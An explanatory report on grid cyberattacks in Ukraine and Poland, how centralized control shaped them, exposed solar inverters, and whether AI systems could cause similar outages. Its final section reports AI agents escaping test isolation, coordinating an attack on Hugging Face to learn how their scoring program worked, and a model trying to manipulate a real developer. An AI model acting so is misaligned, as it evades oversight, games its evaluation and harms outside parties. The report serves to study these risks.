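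The intruders had reached this plant from a wind farm. Both sites used a private mobile network to communicate with a distribution company, and any device on that network could contact any other. The intruders used the wind farm's router to find a device at the plant that still had its default password. From there they reached the programmable logic controllers, the industrial computers that run the plant's machinery. They set the controllers to stop and locked them with a new password. Staff began restoring the controllers from backups at about 7:30 a.m., but the intruders remained in the network until after 10.

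Across the 2022 and 2025 attacks, the intruders interrupted electricity supply or production at two of these targets:

| Date | Target | Control path | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Substations of a Ukrainian energy company | Malware built to send IEC 104 commands to RTUs | Defenders stopped the attack | Netresec; ESET |
| October 2022 | A Ukrainian energy facility | The facility's own SCADA system | Outage of unknown size and length | The Record |
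| 29 December 2025 | At least 30 Polish wind and solar farms | VPN devices, then default passwords | Remote control lost, generation continued | CERT Polska |
| 29 December 2025 | A large Polish heat and power plant | VPN accounts, then the domain controller | Security software blocked the wiper | CERT Polska |
| 29 December 2025 | A smaller Polish heat and power plant | A private mobile network, then the plant's controllers | Turbine stopped briefly, customers kept heat and power | CERT Polska |

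### Which Russian agency attacked Poland?

ESET (2026) attributed the Polish attack to Sandworm with medium confidence in January, because the malware and methods resembled those of the group's earlier wiper attacks. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* attributes it to ELECTRUM with moderate confidence, based on the firm's work responding to the incident.

CERT Polska disagreed. It found that the hacked servers and routers the intruders had used largely matched those of another group, which Cisco calls Static Tundra and other firms call Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. That group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but nobody had publicly linked it to a destructive attack before. CERT Polska found some similarities between DynoWiper and Sandworm's tools, but too few to identify the attacker. It did not rule out that Sandworm had taken part.

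At the end of January, ESET published a fuller analysis that attributed only the wiper to Sandworm. ESET had no information about how the intruders got in and said another group might have done the earlier work. That had happened in Ukraine in 2025, when a group called UAC-0099 broke into organizations and then handed selected targets to Sandworm.

ESET suspected Sandworm partly because the group often spreads wipers through a company's domain controller, as the intruders did here, and had spied on Polish energy companies before. ESET also knew of no other recently active group that had used wipers against targets in the EU. This last reason is weak because it would also count against any group carrying out its first such attack. ESET acknowledged one point against its theory. Sandworm had usually hidden its work in Poland, either by only spying or by disguising a wiper as ransomware.

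CERT Polska found that the servers and routers it linked to Static Tundra were also used to deploy the wiper. This counts against a handover between two groups, which would otherwise explain why ESET and CERT Polska reached different answers. If Sandworm did take over for the final stage, it probably used Static Tundra's infrastructure.

In July 2026, Western governments blamed the attack on the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service. In *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, the UK government, jointly with EU member states, attributes it to the agency's Centre 16. In the statement *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) accuses the centre of sabotage in Poland, including at heat and power plants. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomes the EU's findings.

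None of these statements includes evidence about the Polish attack. According to The Record, the United States and a dozen allies warned the same day that Centre 16 was scanning the internet for devices with weak or default passwords. Such scanning fits what happened at the wind farms, but many other attackers look for these devices too.

The British statement also says that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. The figure appears to be based on the number of customers of the large heat and power plant, but CERT Polska says only that this plant supplies *heat* to nearly half a million customers. The wiper was aimed at ordinary computers, and ESET found nothing in it that could operate industrial equipment. It's therefore unclear whether the wiper would have cut off heat or electricity even if it had worked.

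The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant. But the intruders reached that plant through a wind farm they had already compromised and disabled its converters in the same way, so the attack was very probably part of the same operation.

The FSB is the more likely culprit for the intrusion, because CERT Polska had evidence from many sites, while ESET's conclusion was about a wiper at one company. It is still unknown who wrote that wiper. If the FSB was responsible, the team behind the 2015 and 2016 blackouts did not carry out the Polish attack, and a second Russian agency has shown that it can disrupt a power plant through its control system.

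The dispute is also a reason for caution about who carried out the Ukrainian attacks. ESET and Dragos looked for familiar tools, methods and targets in Poland, much as analysts had done after the Ukrainian blackouts, and this may have led them to the wrong agency. The US indictment, however, also supports the attribution of the Ukrainian attacks.

### Why are there so few known outages?

Cyberattacks in 2015, 2016 and October 2022 are the only three publicly known to have caused power outages in Ukraine. No single explanation for why there are so few known cases fits the whole period.

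Such attacks are difficult, but how difficult depends on the goal. The Kyiv intruders reached fewer machines than they wanted, and the developers of Industroyer2 had to know their target substations in advance. Yet the October 2022 attack relied on tools already in the network, and at the smaller Polish plant, the intruders stopped the turbine eleven days after they began scanning the mobile network. A capable team can evidently open some breakers or stop a machine, but none of these attacks kept a large area without power for days.

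Better defence has also helped. Defenders stopped both Industroyer2 and DynoWiper. John Hultquist of Mandiant credited Ukraine's defenders with keeping the October 2022 incident isolated, and said Russian groups "keep coming back". ESET investigated more than ten destructive Sandworm incidents in 2025, almost all in Ukraine. These incidents show that the group was still active, but they were not necessarily attempts to cut power, because most destructive malware only erases data. ESET and Mandiant sell security services and have an interest in showing that defence works, but CERT Polska, a public body, confirms that security software blocked the wiper at the large Polish plant. The Polish wind farms, which used default passwords, were much less well protected.

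Russia may have less use for cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid because it can also attack the grid with missiles. Missiles are not necessarily cheaper, but they can destroy a transformer, whereas a crew can simply close a breaker that a cyberattack has opened. In October 2022, missile strikes caused so much disruption that Mandiant could not measure what the cyberattack had added. This explanation does not apply to 2017 to 2021, before Russia began its missile campaign against the grid, or to Poland, where a missile strike would risk war with NATO. If it is right, cyber sabotage should be more attractive in countries that Russia is not openly fighting. The Polish attack fits this prediction, but a single case is weak support.

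Russia may have held back in some of the years before 2022, when another blackout could have brought sanctions or retaliation. It is hard to believe it was holding back in Ukraine after the invasion. The evidence of restraint in Poland is mixed. The intruders left the wind farms generating, perhaps out of caution or perhaps because they had prepared only to destroy equipment, but they stopped a turbine at the smaller plant in the middle of winter.

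Some attacks have probably gone unreported or unrecognized. The October 2022 outage became public about a year later, and its location was not disclosed. At the smaller Polish plant, the turbine stopped during maintenance, so staff blamed a contractor and reported the event for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it knew of the other attacks that day, and still needed more than three months. According to The Record, investigators could reconstruct the intrusion only because one router ran older software that preserved its logs when the intruders reset it.

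If the turbine had stopped on another day, the plant might still be blaming the contractor, so the number of known cases is a minimum. Any missing cases are more likely to be short stoppages, or outages hidden among Ukraine's wartime power cuts, than large peacetime blackouts. A large peacetime blackout would attract investigators, as the 2015 attack did.

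## How much did centralized control matter?

The 2015 attack could not have worked without remote control, which let the intruders open breakers at more than 50 substations without visiting any of them. Remote control is centralized only when one control point or login reaches many sites. Centralization made each stolen login more useful, but the intruders still had to take over many control points. The weak barriers between the office and control networks probably mattered more than centralization.

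### What one operator screen could reach

In its study, E-ISAC describes the companies' automation as part of their appeal to attackers. It also lists "common centralized control points" among six things an attacker might consider when choosing a target.

This is weaker support than it seems, because the remark about automation concerns remote control and the control points appear only in a list of examples. According to the study, the reason for choosing these companies "remains an open debate". The intruders may have attacked where they already had access, a possibility also on the list.

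The events in the control rooms are better evidence. From a dispatcher's screen, the intruders could operate every substation that the dispatcher controlled without entering a separate password for each. If each substation had required its own login, the intruders would have needed more than 50 logins, and switching between substations would have slowed them down. The company that saved one substation by cutting off remote access might then have had time to save several.

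### Seventeen dispatch centres in three companies

Control was less centralized than the outcome suggests. The intruders had to break into three companies and learn three distribution management systems. Within those companies, they took over at least 17 local dispatch centres, each controlling only about three of the affected substations.

Dividing control this way didn't stop the attackers. E-ISAC suggests that some such attacks may work best from local dispatch centres, because these have the most direct connection to the substations. Several attackers can also work at once, each at a different centre. The variety of software also gave limited protection. The attackers needed a plan that worked with all three distribution management systems, so they aimed their destructive tools at things the companies had in common, such as Windows computers.

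Because control was divided among three regions, the intruders needed more time and people. With one control room for all three, they might have needed only one intrusion and a smaller team. It is unclear whether the division also reduced the damage, because the published accounts do not include the number of other dispatch centres the intruders tried to reach.

The Kyiv attack adds little to the case against centralization, since it blacked out one substation and bypassed the control software.

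Whitehead and colleagues blame the 2015 outages on "a handful of small network design and control shortcomings", including the badly configured firewall and the password-only VPN.

Two hypothetical changes help to compare these shortcomings with centralization. If a company had kept its control arrangements but closed every route from the office network and the internet to the dispatchers' computers, the intruders could not have used the stolen passwords to open breakers. If it had instead left those routes open and divided its substations among twice as many dispatch centres, the intruders could have logged in to more centres, as they had already done at 17.

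Weak network separation therefore did more than centralization to make the attack possible, though centralization mainly determined its size. This is a judgement, because intruders with months to work might have found another way in even if the networks had been better separated.

### Areas of responsibility

A company can keep one control system and still limit what an intruder can do from each part of it by setting areas of responsibility, which restrict the equipment that each user or workstation may operate. In E-ISAC's example, one workstation controls the breakers in the east of the network and another controls those in the west, so an intruder who takes over the eastern workstation cannot open a western breaker from it.

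Control software can restrict control of each area of the grid by user name, workstation, or both. If it uses both, a dispatcher responsible for the east can operate eastern breakers only from an eastern workstation, and an intruder needs a login and a workstation that are both assigned to that area.

Limiting access by user name alone would probably have done little to stop the intruders in 2015. They had many logins, including those of administrators, who often have access to every area or can give it to themselves.

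A limit based on workstations would have protected better against stolen passwords, but the intruders had taken over workstations at many dispatch centres, each of which presumably covered its own district. The limit might have stopped the DMS client that they ran on an outside computer, but only if the server could reliably recognize the company's own workstations instead of relying on a name that any client could supply.

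It also matters where the system stores and checks these permissions. Depending on the product, the check may happen on the workstation, in the control application or in the company's login directory. If the system relies on the directory, an intruder with administrator rights over it may be able to give himself permissions for every area.

An attacker can also avoid the check by sending commands straight to the substations. E-ISAC warned in March 2016 that attackers might do this if they met such limits, and nine months later the Kyiv intruders used Industroyer to send commands this way.

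Areas of responsibility also have an operational drawback. At night or during a storm, one dispatcher may have to take over a colleague's district, so the company needs a way to combine areas. An intruder who finds it can also use it to control more than one area.

### What does splitting control do to the odds?

In an example with invented numbers, a utility has 50 substations. A control domain is the group of substations an intruder can operate after one successful break-in. Each domain has a 10% chance of being compromised in a given period, and an intruder who gets in cuts the power at every substation in that domain.

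If all 50 substations belong to one domain, the utility has a 10% chance of losing all of them and otherwise loses none. The average loss is 0.10 × 50 = 5 substations.

If the utility divides the 50 substations into five independent domains of ten, each with a 10% chance of being lost, the average loss is still five substations, because 5 × 0.10 × 10 = 5. But the chance of losing all 50 is now 0.10⁵, or 0.001%. The chance of losing at least one domain is 1 − 0.90⁵, or about 41%.

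| Substations lost | One domain | Five independent domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 59% |
| 10 | 0% | 33% |
| 20 | 0% | 7.3% |
| 30 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 40 | 0% | 0.045% |
| 50 | 10% | 0.001% |

Splitting control replaces rare, very large outages with more frequent, smaller ones. This helps only if losing 50 substations at once is worse than losing ten on five separate occasions.

One large outage would usually be worse than several smaller ones at different times if crews have to restore power by hand. If the same crews serve the whole company and restore substations at a steady rate, losing twice as many substations doubles the restoration time and quadruples the total time without power, summed over all substations. Total outage time is therefore proportional to the square of the number of substations lost. That square averages 250 with one control domain and 70 with five, so splitting control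 would reduce the expected total outage time by 72%, even though the average number of substations lost stays the same.

The example assumes that each of the five small domains is as well protected as the single large one, which may not hold because the utility has to spread its security staff over more systems. If the chance of compromise rose to 15% per domain, the utility would lose 7.5 substations on average and have a 56% chance of losing at least one domain. The expected outage time would still be about half that of the single domain, because very large outages would remain rare.

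### When domains share a login directory

The calculation depends much more heavily on the domains being independent. If all five use the same login directory, and an intruder who controls it can enter every domain, the five domains are really one. If the directory is also the only way in, the chance of losing all 50 substations goes back up to 10%.

Even a small shared weakness can make losing every substation much more likely. Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance of taking over the directory, and the remaining risk to each domain is independent, so that each still has a 10% chance of compromise overall. The average loss is still five substations, but the chance of losing all of them rises to about 2%, 2,000 times as high as with fully independent domains.

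Shared access probably explains how the 2015 intruders got into so many dispatch centres. If 17 centres had been independent, each with a 10% chance of compromise, the chance of losing them all would have been one in 100 million billion. That figure understates the intruders' chances, because they chose their targets and had months to work on them. Still, getting into so many centres would have been much easier if those within each company shared logins and a VPN.

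The intruders had compromised at least one company's login directory, but no published account shows which logins they used to enter each dispatch centre. If shared logins let them into several centres, the companies had spread dispatching across those centres while still controlling access centrally.

Whitehead and colleagues recommend that a control system have its own login directory, separate from the office one. E-ISAC recommends dividing the directory into segments with limited trust between them. Either change would make the real domains more like the independent ones in the example, but a separate directory shared by all dispatch centres would still be a single point of failure for the control network.

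### Fewer control points are easier to watch

More control points also mean more places to defend. Whitehead and colleagues argue that the Ukrainian companies should have allowed control from only a few servers and workstations, which would have given the intruders fewer ways in and let staff respond faster.

This proposal is compatible with splitting control. Whitehead and colleagues want fewer machines that can issue commands, while areas of responsibility limit how many substations each machine can reach. A company could do both by using a few closely watched workstations that each cover one district.

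Centralized control also helps a company notice an attack. When breakers open in several districts within minutes, a dispatcher who sees the whole network has reason to suspect more than ordinary faults. Staff at separate local centres may each see only a local fault and start looking for a fallen line. Seeing the whole network also speeds up repairs, which is why the 2015 intruders tried to block the dispatchers' view of it.

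Solar power shows the risk of having no such overview. PV Tech's *Researchers find almost 8,000 European solar energy systems exposed to internet cyberattacks* describes a search by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and the security company Modat, published in October 2026. They found 7,942 systems at European solar and wind sites that anyone could reach over the internet, many still on default settings. In some cases a visitor could control an entire solar park. Modat's founder, Soufian El Yadmani, called such installations "fragmented, often exposed to the internet and not always monitored".

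### Is dispersed solar power really decentralized?

Solar panels produce direct current, and an inverter converts it to the alternating current that the grid uses. The inverter also controls how much power an installation supplies. IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) notes that modern inverters usually have an internet connection for remote control.

*Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah et al., 2026) presents the 2025 attack on Polish wind and solar farms as a shift from attacking control centres, as in Ukraine, to attacking dispersed devices. The Polish equipment was physically dispersed, but dispersed sites can still share a remote service, a password or a device model. If one break-in or one flaw gives an attacker access to all of them, they form a single control domain, however far apart they are and whoever owns them.

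Manufacturers' cloud services are the clearest case of centralized control. Owners use them to check how much electricity their solar panels produce, and manufacturers use them to change settings and install updates. An expert group that advises the European Commission examined the risk this creates in a report published around the end of September 2026. According to Clubic's *Des pirates pourraient éteindre des milliers de panneaux solaires à distance*, the group's 11 experts came from bodies including the association of European transmission operators and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

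The experts rated three scenarios as high-risk: an attacker breaking into a manufacturer's cloud service, a manufacturer hiding a backdoor in its products under pressure from a government, and an intruder getting past the firewall at a large solar plant. The first two could affect many sites at once. The report is a consensus of the group's experts, not the Commission's opinion, according to pv magazine's *EU expert group urges curbs on high-risk solar suppliers* (2026).

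The experts compared the power an attacker might control with the 3,000 megawatts (MW) that the continental European grid keeps in reserve for a sudden loss of generation. That reserve equals about 0.7% of the EU's 406,000 MW of solar capacity in 2025. A manufacturer whose cloud service reached 1% of that capacity could switch off more than the reserve on a very sunny day. To keep every domain below 3,000 MW at full output, the EU would have to divide its solar capacity into at least 136 independent domains of equal size.

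An intruder who opens a distribution breaker may cut off customers at once, but if solar installations stop, the reserve can make up for the lost generation, and customers may notice nothing until the loss exceeds the reserve. Many small break-ins at different times would therefore do little harm to the wider grid, while one large break-in could cause extensive outages. So splitting control is more valuable for solar power than in the example with 50 substations.

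Sites that have no common control room can still be attacked together if they use the same kind of device. Clubic reports that on the night of 11 October 2026, attackers took over Danfoss refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets and started a defrost cycle that did not stop. Temperatures in some refrigerated cabinets reached 50°C. The shops belonged to competing chains, including Intermarché and Leclerc, but they used controllers from the same manufacturer, mostly old models that it no longer updated.

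Raymaker and colleagues found 66,379 solar power systems exposed to the internet in more than 150 countries. The most common brand, the German manufacturer SMA, appeared on 8.8% of them, and most brands appeared on far fewer. This variety should limit what an attacker can do with a single flaw, although SMA's share is still more than 5,800 systems.

The variety may also be partly superficial. The researchers could not identify a brand for 54% of the systems. When they checked a sample by hand, nearly all had generic control pages of the kind that installers adapt or manufacturers supply for others to rebrand. Two systems with different logos may therefore run the same software. Other companies managed equipment from several manufacturers through their own platforms, which creates a new shared control point.

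About 3% of the exposed systems, roughly 2,000, were fleet portals, which let an installer or operator manage several devices or sites. Aggregators, companies that manage the combined output of many small installations, need the same kind of access. Someone who breaks into such a portal is in much the same position as the intruders who took over a Ukrainian dispatcher's screen.

Internet scans probably understate this centralization. They find devices that accept connections from outside, but may miss an inverter that only makes outgoing connections to its manufacturer's cloud service. The manufacturer, or anyone who has broken into that service, could still control the inverter.

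### How much damage could shared control do?

Raymaker and colleagues simulated an attack on the power grid of Oahu, Hawaii. They identified 571 exposed and vulnerable solar systems there, with a combined capacity of 41.1 MW, and calculated the most harmful way to operate them. In the simulation, voltage fell more than 10% below normal at 18 of the grid's 37 connection points, and six of its 89 transmission lines were overloaded. Such conditions can damage equipment or cause protective relays to disconnect parts of the grid.

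This is an upper limit because it assumes an attacker who controls all the systems at once and knows how to use them to do the most harm. The researchers also used a synthetic model of the grid, and they inferred what an attacker could do from scans and product manuals rather than by breaking in. Oahu's grid is small and not connected to any other, so 41.1 MW matters far more there than it would in continental Europe. But voltage problems are local, so a large reserve elsewhere does not necessarily solve them.

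Dispersal provides some protection. According to NIST's *Cybersecurity for Smart Inverters*, one badly configured inverter is unlikely to have much effect on the grid, but many at once could. An attacker who has to break into rooftop systems one by one gains very little from each. A shared cloud service or a common flaw removes that protection by letting an attacker compromise many systems at once.

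### Would changing suppliers help?

European policy has focused on who makes the inverters. China has about 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity for solar and battery inverters, according to the IEA. In April 2026, the European Commission barred EU-funded clean energy projects from using inverters from countries it considers high-risk. S&P Global's *EU PV, storage inverter funding ban could reflect shift toward clean energy* (2026) reports that the rule was due to apply to grid-connected projects from November.

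This reduces the risk that a hostile government will use a manufacturer's access, but it does not by itself reduce the number of sites that one manufacturer can reach. If project owners all switched from a Chinese supplier to the same European one, an outsider who broke into the new supplier's cloud service could control just as many inverters.

European Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that depending on a very small number of inverter suppliers could "pose a significant security risk", according to pv magazine's *EU moves to restrict funding for projects using inverters from high-risk suppliers* (2026). The Commission's *EU launches new toolbox to strengthen ICT supply chain security* recommends that organizations buy from several vendors, but this creates independent domains only if the vendors do not share software or a cloud service.

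Lithuania has restricted remote control of inverters in new installations since May 2025 and in existing ones since May 2026. The IEA notes that owners will have to retrofit some of the existing installations.

Small installations remain the largest gap in the rules. The IEA expects the EU funding rule to apply directly only to large projects with EU money, not to most rooftop systems. When NREL's *Supply Chain Cybersecurity Recommendations for Solar Photovoltaics* appeared, mandatory US grid security standards similarly exempted solar plants below 75 MW. Such a threshold applies to each site separately, so ten thousand 10 kW rooftop systems would all be exempt even if one company could control their combined 100 MW through a single account.

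## Could an AI system do the same?

An AI system could cause an outage like the Ukrainian ones by breaking into a power company's network, either on somebody's orders or on its own. It could also cause one without breaking in, if the company had given it permission to operate breakers.

By December 2026, AI models had carried out many of the steps of the 2015 attack separately in tests. None of those tests involved a working power company with people defending it. No AI system is publicly known to have caused a power outage.

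### Taking over an office network

The 2015 intruders spent about nine months exploring the companies' networks, stealing passwords and taking over at least one directory server.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this kind of work on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. A range called The Last Ones divides an attack on a company's office network into 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported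 that a newer version of the model succeeded in six of ten attempts.

The Last Ones is a small network with no defenders, so AISI built a harder range called Zero Energy. It imitates a research company with three separate login directories, a dedicated workstation for administrators and protective software on its computers, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not plant a route for attackers to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. But two OpenAI models solved it in every run they finished, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

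| Range | Model | Published | Runs completed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (office network) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control) | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None | AISI |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | AISI |
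| Zero Energy (hardened office network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 | Mathur |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 | Mathur |

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. A model that succeeds half the time on average would succeed in three or fewer of ten attempts about 17% of the time. The Zero Energy results are more decisive, because the older model failed every time and the two newer ones succeeded every time.

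To solve Zero Energy, a model had to obtain the stored password data of the research directory's administrator. The 2015 intruders did something similar at Prykarpattiaoblenergo, where they compromised a directory server and may have cracked the passwords on it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Comparing 15 hours with nine months would be misleading, because the intruders in Ukraine had to wait for people to open attachments, learn how dispatchers worked and avoid attracting attention. The models did not have to do any of this. But an intruder who works fast does not always get caught. In 2016, the Kyiv intruders tried one password on more than 100 computers in rapid succession and still had five days on the control network before the blackout.

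Failed attempts had no consequences for the models in these tests. If an AI system had a 60% chance of taking over each of three separate companies, it would succeed at all three on the first try only about 22% of the time. At a 30% chance per company, that would fall to about 3%. The system could try again, but each failure would give a company another chance to notice.

### Learning the control systems

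The 2015 intruders also had to learn three different DMSs. Neither of AISI's office ranges tests anything like this.

Cooling Tower comes closer. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but this showed little about its skill with such systems, because it got stuck in the part of the range that imitates an ordinary office network. In May, the newer version became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding three times.

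Booz Allen, the consulting firm that reconstructed the 2015 attack, has since tested whether AI models can attack real industrial equipment. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) describes a Virginia laboratory arranged like a factory, with hundreds of devices, including controllers, a SCADA system and a robotic arm. ("OT", or operational technology, means computers that run physical equipment.) The testers told the models which parts of the network to work in but gave them no manuals or engineering documents. The models met all eight objectives, and one got from the network's outer edge to the control equipment in just over 16 minutes.

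In one test, a model tried to take over the control-room displays but changed the wrong copy of the operator screen. When nothing happened, it looked for the copy in use and changed that instead. It also found a gateway with open, logged-in connections to 14 devices, so it could have sent commands to all of them from one place. The 2015 intruders had the same kind of access through a dispatcher's workstation.

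These results suggest that an unfamiliar DMS would not stop a current model for long. A DMS is designed to let a dispatcher find a breaker on a diagram and open it, which is probably easier than much of what the models did in the laboratory.

But Booz Allen's laboratory imitated a factory, and the firm chose the objectives. Its models had to stop for a person's approval before doing anything physical. Firewalls and other defences slowed them, and one controller at first rejected a command to stop. The models mostly relied on default passwords and the devices' own protocols, so the results are weaker evidence about equipment whose owner has changed the passwords and requires proof of who sent a command.

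The 2015 attackers also wrote faulty firmware for the substations' serial-to-Ethernet converters. The published tests do not show whether a model could write such firmware for a particular converter. It may not need to, since the attackers at the Polish wind farms disabled converters in 2025 just by logging in with default passwords and changing the settings.

### Working in several places at once

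Several people operated the breakers in 2015, working through at least 17 local dispatch centres in about an hour. An AI system can run many copies of itself, and an incident in July 2026 showed that such copies can organize themselves on a large scale.

OpenAI was testing AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, by giving tens of thousands of them exercises in exploiting software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research.

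About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the message board while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their work. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own exercise to gather information for the rest. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as "a sprawling hierarchy".

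The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They had too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable". The exact numbers may therefore be wrong, but tens of thousands of messages are good evidence that the coordination took place.

Seven hundred agents would be about 41 for each of the 17 dispatch centres. AI also adds least to coordination, since Industroyer's launcher could already start an attack on several machines at a preset time in 2016. Agents that communicate could still be useful if something unexpected happened. In 2015, for example, one company disabled the account the intruders were using, forcing them to switch to another.

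### What the tests leave out

No one watched AISI's ranges for intruders, and the models it tested faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In Zero Energy, AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no real users. A setup mistake put the models further inside the network than AISI intended, though without any logins. AISI had also removed the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with an attack.

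Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. The results also do not show that a model could evade a good security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But Haigh added that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks.

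The lack of defenders matters less for a comparison with 2015 than it might seem, because the Ukrainian companies apparently had nobody watching their control networks continuously. Ten years later, the Polish wind farms still used default passwords. An AI system that can only beat undefended networks would have had plenty to attack in both cases.

The tests may also understate what the models can do. AISI calls the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models had limited budgets and no human help, but a real attacker could spend more and step in when a model got stuck.

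One real intrusion is a partial test. The security firm Dragos analysed a break-in at several Mexican government organizations by an attacker using commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude. Smart Water Magazine reports that when the attacker asked Claude to map the internal network, the model identified a server connected to a water utility's industrial equipment. The attacker had shown no previous interest in such equipment. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the models produced no new technique for attacking control systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the water controls.

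### Would an AI system attack without being told to?

The Hugging Face agents had no orders to attack the company. Many of them had been given exercises that were impossible to solve because of errors in the test. They looked for a way to trick the program that scored their work, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Agents joined in even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task.

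AISI had a similar incident that same month. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI ran 122 tests with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the tests, or about 8%. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to manipulate a real software developer. The Ukrainian intrusions also began with manipulation, when the attackers persuaded employees to let them in. AISI's ranges leave out this step.

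AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", according to Mobile Europe, but said that the models were not on sale in the form it had tested. It saw no clear sign of anything similar outside tests. OpenAI told Defense One (2026) that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold in the normal ChatGPT setup. This is the company's own figure. A hundredfold drop would also reduce a rate of one run in 20 only to one in 2,000, which may still mean many cases if people use a model often enough.

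Both incidents began with hacking exercises, and they show that a model assigned to break into systems may go on to attack somebody outside the exercise. They are much weaker evidence that a model doing ordinary office work would attack a power company, because an outage would rarely help it finish its task.

An accident is easier to imagine. An agent that entered a control network while looking for something else could interrupt communications just by scanning it. The 2015 intruders apparently avoided this risk. Such an interruption would be more likely to disable dispatchers' screens than to cut customers' power, because a closed breaker stays closed when its link to the control room fails.

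One of the investigators, writing for Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. Cotra, quoted by Defense One, wrote that another jump of the same size "could put us in very dangerous territory".

### An AI system that already has permission

A power company could also give an AI system an account on its DMS and let it operate breakers. The tests above are not relevant here, because the AI would not need to steal a password or get past a firewall.

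The control system would do little to stop the AI, whose account would have the right permissions. Neither select-before-operate nor the substation's interlock is designed to prevent an authorized user from opening a healthy breaker.

An AI system could cut power without being hostile. It could misjudge an unusual situation, follow a goal such as preventing overloads in a way nobody intended, or be deceived by an outsider. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, an older study from Georgetown University's CSET, describes how false sensor readings can make an industrial system adjust itself in ways that cause damage. Similarly, false readings of a dangerous overload might lead an AI dispatcher to open a line's breaker to protect it.

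Some networks already have switches that reroute power automatically after a fault. Engineers write the rules for this kind of automation and can work out in advance what it will do. It is much harder to predict the behavior of a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

It is unclear how many grid operators let AI recommend or carry out switching, but the US government is preparing for the possibility. In April 2026, the US Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) announced a facility for evaluating models that support grid management. In July, the department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) announced a testbed for language models and AI agents in power systems. NLR, a US national energy laboratory, is researching systems that would control solar panels, batteries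 and other small installations in real time. These projects show interest in AI control, but they are not evidence that any utility lets AI operate its breakers.

The main official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published on 3 December 2025 with American partners and agencies from six other countries. CISA warns that a model of an industrial process can become less accurate over time and that AI can bypass safety procedures. ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Release Guidance on Securing AI-Integrated OT* lists four principles: understand AI, assess whether a particular use is justified, set up governance that includes testing, and keep human operators overseeing the AI, with a plan for incidents. Utilities are not required to follow these principles.

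Industrial security experts have been cautious even about letting AI defend control systems. The SANS Institute recommended using AI to support engineers and security staff rather than to replace them. At a December 2026 event covered in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure*, Walid Dimachkie of the security company Appgate said that security software that automatically shuts off a suspicious device could also shut off somebody's clean water. A false alarm from such software could therefore cause an outage.

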